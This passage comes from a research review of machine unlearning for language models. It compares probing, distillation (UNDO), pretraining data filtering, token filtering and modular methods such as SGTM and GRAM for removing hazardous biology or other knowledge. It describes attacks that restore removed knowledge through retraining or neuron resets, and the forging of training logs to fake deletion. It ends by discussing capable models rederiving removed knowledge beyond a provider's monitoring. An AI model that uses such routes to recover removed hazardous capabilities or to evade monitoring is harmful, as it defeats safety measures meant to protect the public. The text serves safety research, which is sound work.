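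Shkabrii and colleagues reduced this risk by training their probes only on the retain set, so the probes couldn't have learned the forgotten answers. They then tested whether the probes could predict tokens in the forget set. The probes recovered fewer forgotten tokens from PINT than from any other method. Training only on the retain set also makes the attack more realistic, since someone who downloads a model usually has ordinary text but not the deleted data.

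The strongest evidence against the objection is an experiment that gets the model to use the information again. One training step restored the trigger, and resetting a few dozen neurons brought back suppressed answers in the cybersecurity models, though neither change could have added much new knowledge.

The objection is also stronger while a provider keeps the weights private. An attacker who has the weights can use a probe to read the information, whether or not the model could have used it unaided.

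For foundational knowledge, the objection is harder to answer because there is no model retrained without that knowledge to compare the probe's results against. If a probe recovers facts about viruses from an unlearned model, it may have found hidden knowledge, or it may have derived the facts from the medical knowledge that the model was supposed to keep.

### Why weights and training logs cannot prove deletion

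Liu's point that different datasets can produce the same weights goes back to Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Most training proceeds in small batches, and each step depends only on the average gradient over a batch:

w_new = w − η · (1/b) · (sum of the gradients on the b examples).

Suppose a batch has two examples whose gradients for some weight are 1 and 3. Their average is 2, so another batch with gradients of 2 and 2 would change the weight by the same amount. If the person whose data produced the gradient of 3 asks for deletion, the company can point out that training without that data could have produced the same model. Under a definition of unlearning based only on the weights, the company has already complied and need not change the model.

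A training log doesn't prove that a model was trained without the deleted data. In a scheme called proof of learning, a company records the weights at regular points, along with the data and settings used in between, and an auditor repeats some of the steps. Different hardware rounds numbers differently, so the auditor has to accept small errors. Thudi and colleagues showed that a dishonest company can exploit this by finding, for each batch that contains the deleted example, a batch without it that gives nearly the same step, and logging that batch instead. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes the same attack, in which the forged log remains valid without listing the deleted example.

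Forging the log of a large language model would require finding substitutes for a great many batches, which could be impractical. Forging should be easiest for text that resembles a lot of other text, because it has many good substitutes. For example, a sentence that places Montreal in Canada has thousands of substitutes, while a page of random digits may have none.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that definitions of approximate unlearning based on closeness to a retrained model are incorrect. That conclusion is too strong for the (ε, δ) definition, which compares the probabilities of different models rather than individual sets of weights. Training with and without a record might produce the same weights, but with very different probabilities. The definition still makes sense, but an auditor who receives only one model can't check it, because that model provides very little evidence of how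 probable it was.

Thudi and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the unlearning procedure instead of the model. A company would use an unlearning algorithm with known properties and provide evidence that it ran the algorithm correctly. One way to do this is verifiable computation, which lets an outsider check that a program ran as claimed.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues show what this could look like for a very simple model. They fixed 544 image filters by hand before looking at any data, then fitted only a final layer whose weights depend on sums over the training examples. To delete a picture, they subtracted its share of the sums and rechecked the few other choices that might change. In 2,400 deletion requests, the result matched retraining every time, up to rounding error. But the classifier was right on only 49% of CIFAR-10 photographs. When they replaced the handmade filters with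 a large pretrained network, accuracy rose to 98%, but the guarantee then covered only the data added afterwards, not anything the network had learned in pretraining.

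## Models trained so that knowledge is absent or removable

Bhattacharjee and colleagues could guarantee deletion only for what their classifier learned after pretraining. For knowledge that a language model acquires during pretraining, the strongest assurance comes from weights that never held it, or held it only in a part the developer can delete. Producing such weights requires training a model at least partly from scratch. A developer can filter the training text, reserve part of the network for a sensitive subject, or wait until after unlearning and copy the unlearned model's behavior into a fresh network.

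### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their models. If p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token y after text x, the student minimizes the average over many texts of

Σ_y p_T(y|x) · log(p_T(y|x) / p_S(y|x)),

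which is zero when the two models agree completely.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, began by using distillation to show that matching a retrained model's outputs is not enough for unlearning. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone, which is what perfect unlearning of Korean should produce. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, until almost no difference remained. They did the same with a network that started from random weights.

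Both students now behaved like their teacher. But when the researchers retrained all three models on Korean, the formerly bilingual student recovered the language much faster. The student that had started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the teacher. The results were the same for 300-million-parameter models meant to lose multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction.

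The bilingual model started with weights that could process Korean, and it could match the teacher just by changing how those weights affected its output. A randomly initialized student has no such weights, and it learns from distillation only what the teacher's probabilities reflect. For the same reason, it would inherit none of the disconnected features in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' proof.

A developer who needs unlearning has no perfect teacher to distill from, so Lee and colleagues made imperfect ones with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to assign equal probability to every possible next token on forget-set text. They distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialized network, using the original training text. Every student resisted retraining better than its teacher, and some were nearly as resistant as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

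The researchers had to label less than 0.01% of the training text, which they used for the unlearning step. The rest needed no labels because the student is trained to match the teacher's predictions rather than the actual next word. On Korean text, the student therefore learns only to match the predictions of a teacher that has unlearned Korean.

This also means that a student can be no better than its teacher. In the arithmetic experiment, the original model scored about 87% both on addition and subtraction and on multiplication and division. After MaxEnt, it scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. After RMU, it scored 62% and 6.8%, and RMU's student resisted retraining less well than MaxEnt's. A teacher that had lost medicine along with virology would presumably pass on both gaps, and one that still revealed Harry Potter's author when asked about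 a news story could pass that on too.

### Trading compute for robustness

Distilling into a random network costs about as much as training a model again. To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which only partly destroys the unlearned model's weights θ before repairing them by distillation:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ + α · β · N.

N is random noise of the kind used to initialize a network, α is the fraction of each old weight to remove, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each new weight is 40% of the old one plus 6% of a random value. Distillation continues until the model regains at least 95% of its teacher's performance on the retain set or has gone through the training text once.

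Damaging the model more made the lost knowledge return more slowly but lengthened the repair. At the strongest setting, UNDO was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. However, that figure counts training steps, and each distillation step also requires running the teacher model. Running a model on a text usually takes about a third as much compute as training on it, so including the teacher raises the figure to roughly 80–107%. UNDO's clearer advantage over filtering is that it needs far fewer labels.

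The results on hazardous knowledge are weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO, with α = 0.25 and no noise, to Gemma 2 2B after unlearning WMDP's biology or cybersecurity knowledge. The knowledge returned more slowly in every case, but general ability suffered, and the trade-off was about the same as with other methods. The table shows how MMLU scores fell as the researchers destroyed more of the weights.

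| α | MMLU after repair |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 55% |
| 0.25 | 49% |
| 0.35 | 37% |
| 0.6 | 25% |

The last score is no better than guessing. The researchers attribute this to having too little text for the repair. They used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of Gemma's original training data, whereas the language and arithmetic models needed about 35% and 20% of theirs when α was 0.6. The same shares of Gemma's data would be 400 to 700 billion tokens. A company with its own training data and enough compute might do much better, but the researchers didn't test that.

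### Filtering the training text

Before training a model, a developer can leave the unwanted text out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on hazardous biology in *Deep Ignorance*, training each 6.9-billion-parameter model from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

Their filter works in two stages. The first searches every training document for key terms that a language model extracted from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. About 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and pass without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier judges whether the remaining documents concern hazardous biology. The classifier used 0.83% as much compute as training the model.

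The strong version of the filter skips the classifier and drops everything the word search catches, about 8% of documents in the main phase of training and 9% in the final phase. The weak version uses the classifier for the last 50 billion tokens, where it drops about 5%. Much of what such filters remove is harmless. Shilov and colleagues note that the hazardous-biology classifier catches 98% of its targets, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous.

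O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, far above chance, so they used two stricter versions of the test. One keeps only the 868 questions that three other models could not answer from the options alone. The other compares the probabilities of the full answers, as Shone and Dunlap did with cybersecurity.

On the full-answer test, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, over ten times as much as the methods applied after training withstood. Ordinary encyclopedia text quickly undid one of those methods, circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. The same kind of text had no effect on the filtered models. A hospital that fine-tuned a filtered model on harmless text would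 therefore be less likely to restore hazardous knowledge by accident, although medical papers might contain some of what the filter had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 305 million tokens is not much in absolute terms. Anyone able to run a hundred steps of retraining could run thousands. They expect that finding enough good text on genuinely dangerous subjects would be harder.

The filtered models showed no loss of general ability on commonsense and reading tests or on MMLU without its biology subjects. The evaluation also covered high-school and college biology separately, but left out virology and medical genetics because these overlap so much with WMDP. The filter probably did the most unintended damage in those two subjects, so how much adjacent knowledge it removed is still largely unknown.

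Filtered models never saw most of the hazardous text, so they also provide a reference that the tests on WMDP lacked. On the stricter multiple-choice questions, they scored higher than models with circuit breaking. Documents that the filter missed may explain some of the difference, but the difference also supports the suspicion that pushing the score down to 25% goes further than retraining would.

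### Information in the prompt

A model that never learned a fact can still use it when the prompt supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of hazardous-biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstract this way, because it interferes with how a model processes hazardous text, wherever the text comes from. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave the broadest protection, but no model held up when it was retrained and then questioned with the abstract in the prompt.

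How serious this is depends on the user. Someone who already has the right paper gains less from a model that can summarize it, but a model that can search the web may find the paper for someone who wouldn't have known what to look for. The same ability is useful to a provider that wants to keep hazardous knowledge in a separate database that only approved researchers' models can consult.

### Filtering words instead of documents

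Useful and unwanted knowledge often appear in the same document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, and compared dropping whole documents with hiding individual tokens. Their classifier reads the text on both sides of a token because a word like "virus" can be about medicine or computer security. In the strictest version, a placeholder replaces each medical token and the model never learns to predict it.

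The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, hiding tokens reduced ability in biology less than dropping documents did. The largest model trained with hidden tokens scored near chance on two medical exams. It did slightly worse in biology and no worse in other subjects. An ordinary model needs only 1/7,000 as much compute to predict medical text as well as this model does. With document filtering, the figure was about 1/30.

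Document filtering was also much less robust here than in *Deep Ignorance*. Retraining the largest models to the original level on medical text took only 1.5 times as many tokens after document filtering as after RMU, compared with 13 times as many after the strictest token filtering. One likely reason is that medicine appears in all kinds of documents, from news reports to recipes, while the hazardous biology in WMDP is mostly in research papers. Removing the documents that are mainly about medicine therefore leaves many passing mentions.

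A model can learn from small fragments of text. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents, and that a passage can improve a model's ability in a subject without stating any facts about it. Poor labels made their filters less effective. A stricter threshold could make up for this, but it discards more harmless text.

In practice, filtering training data can leave much of the targeted knowledge in the model. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. On a test of harmful capabilities, the model's margin above random guessing fell by 33%, while its useful abilities remained intact.

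### A part of the network that can be deleted

SGTM reserves part of a network for one subject. Wybitul and colleagues used it only to separate biology from other subjects. Shilov and colleagues, who designed SGTM, also deleted the biology part of their 254-million-parameter Wikipedia model by setting that part's weights to zero.

SGTM was compared with two data filters. The weak filter removed only articles labeled as biology, while the strict one also removed those on medicine, chemistry and the environment. SGTM raised the loss on biology more than either filter did. Its loss on the adjacent subjects fell between the two, so it preserved more knowledge of them than the strict filter but less than the weak one. On general subjects, an ordinary model could reach the same loss as SGTM with 5–6% less compute.

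The model with the deleted subnetwork needed retraining on 92 million tokens of biology text to match a normally trained model. The strictly filtered model needed as many, the weakly filtered model 85 million, and the RMU model 13 million. The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the model with the deleted subnetwork needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the normal model had seen. Some of this resistance to retraining may reflect a slightly weaker model overall. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match its general ability, the two recovered at a similar pace in the later stages.

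SGTM's main advantage over filtering is that it handles missing labels better. A filter leaves an unlabeled biology article in the training data. With SGTM, the article's effect falls largely on the biology subnetwork, through the absorption described earlier, and is removed when that subnetwork is deleted. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, the researchers left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After they deleted the Spanish subnetwork, the model's remaining Spanish ability matched what an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens. That is less than 1% of the unlabeled text, and this leakage into the rest of the network shrank as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

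All these models are tiny by current standards and too small for WMDP to measure anything useful. Spanish is also unusually easy to separate from English because so many of its words are different.

### One module for each subject

GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules, extends the idea to several subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed it at the company AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic. Every layer of the network gets a large general block, E₁, and a small module for each sensitive subject, E₂ to E_N. The layer's output for input h is

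m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + … + m_N E_N(h),

where each m is 1 if that part is on and 0 if it is off. The general block is always on. A provider could give a vetted virology laboratory the model with its virology module on, and everyone else the model with the module off or deleted.

During training, a virology paper passes through the general block and the virology module. The paper always updates the module's weights, but it updates the general weights only with a probability that the developer chooses. A higher probability makes the model better at virology but leaves more virology knowledge in the general weights after the module is removed. On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module so that the model learns to work with or without it.

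Roland and colleagues measured the results with a compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means the model predicts a subject as well as an ordinary model did after 60% of its training. On a collection of children's stories, a small GRAM model with its alien module on and its deadline module off scored 0.99 on stories about aliens and 0.61 on stories about deadlines. Models trained on filtered data scored 0.99 and 0.65. Even complete filtering leaves a ratio well above zero, because much of predicting a story about a deadline depends on ordinary English.

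A larger experiment used 800-million-parameter models trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM roughly matched models trained separately on filtered data, both on general text and on the retained and removed subjects. It still roughly matched them after the researchers retrained the models on the missing subjects, while a model unlearned with MaxEnt recovered most of what it had lost. But this retraining used only about half a million tokens, some 600 times fewer than in *Deep Ignorance*.

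When the researchers hid the labels of half the training data, GRAM's ratio on deleted subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering. They chose which labels to hide without regard to content. A real classifier would miss unusual or ambiguous passages more often, and Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question.

In tests on models with up to 5 billion parameters, larger models fell further behind ordinary models of the same size on the deleted subjects, but they were still better at those subjects than smaller models. A larger model learns more from whatever remains, so a company could delete the same module from each new generation and still release models that are steadily better at virology.

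Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. The company has not used GRAM in any of its production models and isn't sure it ever will. Nobody has yet tested how well the separation holds up when a developer later trains the model to follow instructions. The researchers also measured only how well the models predict text, not what they can do for a user.

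### What each approach costs

| Approach | Text that needs labels | Compute | Largest retraining test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation with UNDO | Under 0.01% | 60–80% of the steps of retraining, plus running the teacher | About 8 million tokens |
| Filtered pretraining | All of it | One full training run per version, plus under 1% for the filter | 305 million tokens |
| SGTM | All of it, with some tolerance for gaps | One training run, 5–6% less efficient | 92 million tokens |
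| GRAM | All of it, with some tolerance for gaps | One training run for all versions | 0.5 million tokens |

The last column can't serve as a ranking, because the models differed in size and the researchers stopped at different points. For example, SGTM's figure is the amount that fully restored biology, while the filtered models still had not recovered at 305 million.

Filtering takes the least compute for a developer who is about to train a model and wants only one version of it, but GRAM takes less when several versions are needed. Roland and colleagues needed five training runs to produce five filtered models, and only one to produce the same five versions with GRAM. Because GRAM's modules also worked in combination, that one run yielded 16 possible versions. A more conventional method, training one filtered model and then adding a small LoRA adapter for each subject, performed about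 as well as GRAM for a similar amount of compute, but the adapters interfered with one another when several were on at once.

Applying filtering, SGTM or GRAM to an existing model requires retraining it from scratch. Eldan and Russinovich's Harry Potter method needed only a tiny fraction of the compute used to train the original model, whereas UNDO needs most of the original training compute.

### When the knowledge is foundational

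O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific knowledge because it is precise and comes from a small part of the training text. They expect filtering to work less well on traits such as toxic language, which a model can learn without precise facts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrower behaviors.

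Montreal's location is a specific fact, but a model learns it from an enormous part of the training text. Dropping every source would also remove much of what the model knows about Canada. Hiding individual words would preserve more of the text, but a model could often infer the hidden country from the surrounding sentences. Hazardous virology is a more realistic target because it has its own vocabulary and journals, though the ordinary biology it builds on does not.

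SGTM and GRAM might tolerate some missed sources, since unlabeled text on a subject tends to change the part of the model reserved for that subject. However, the evidence comes from a language and whole fields of study, and a single well-known fact may not have enough distinctive vocabulary for unlabeled text about it to have the same effect. Roland and colleagues mention a similar method that isolates many individual facts, though so far at only one model size.

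The developer also has to choose the subjects before training. When Roland and colleagues raised the number of story topics with their own modules from 4 to 20, general performance held steady, and performance on deleted topics remained well below performance on retained ones. But no company can reserve a module for every person who might later ask for deletion, or for a danger that nobody has foreseen. Distillation after unlearning avoids this problem because the developer can choose what to remove once the model is finished. However, it depends on an unlearned teacher, which has the gaps and side effects that approximate unlearning produces.

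Entanglement between wanted and unwanted knowledge limits all of these approaches. A paper on how a virus evades the immune system also contains ordinary immunology. If only the virology module is trained on the paper, deleting the module removes some immunology too. If the general weights are also trained on it, they retain some virology after the deletion. Adjusting GRAM's settings reduces one of these problems but worsens the other. Roland and colleagues accept that clean separation may be impossible with any method when the unwanted and wanted abilities overlap substantially.

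A model may still be able to acquire the missing knowledge even after perfect filtering. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) proves that complete filtering brings the mutual information between the weights and the removed text to zero, and Deeb and Roger define removal by the same kind of measure. But the remaining text can still support the task, and the proof places no limit on how easily the model could learn it later. The paper also reports that changing some of a model's attention weights without affecting any output was enough to make it slower to retrain than a more heavily filtered model, so slow relearning doesn't prove that knowledge is absent.

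A capable model may be able to recover missing knowledge without retraining by working it out. In the comments on Roland and colleagues' post on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models could do this or could keep learning after release. The reply was that rederiving virology from material in the prompt takes far more compute than remembering it, and that the provider of a closed model could watch for such material. This is a fair defense when the missing knowledge has to come from outside the model. It is weaker when the model can start from the textbook biology it was meant to keep, because the prompt may contain nothing suspicious. The provider would then have to recognize the danger in the model's reasoning or answers, and it could not monitor copies that others run once the weights are public.
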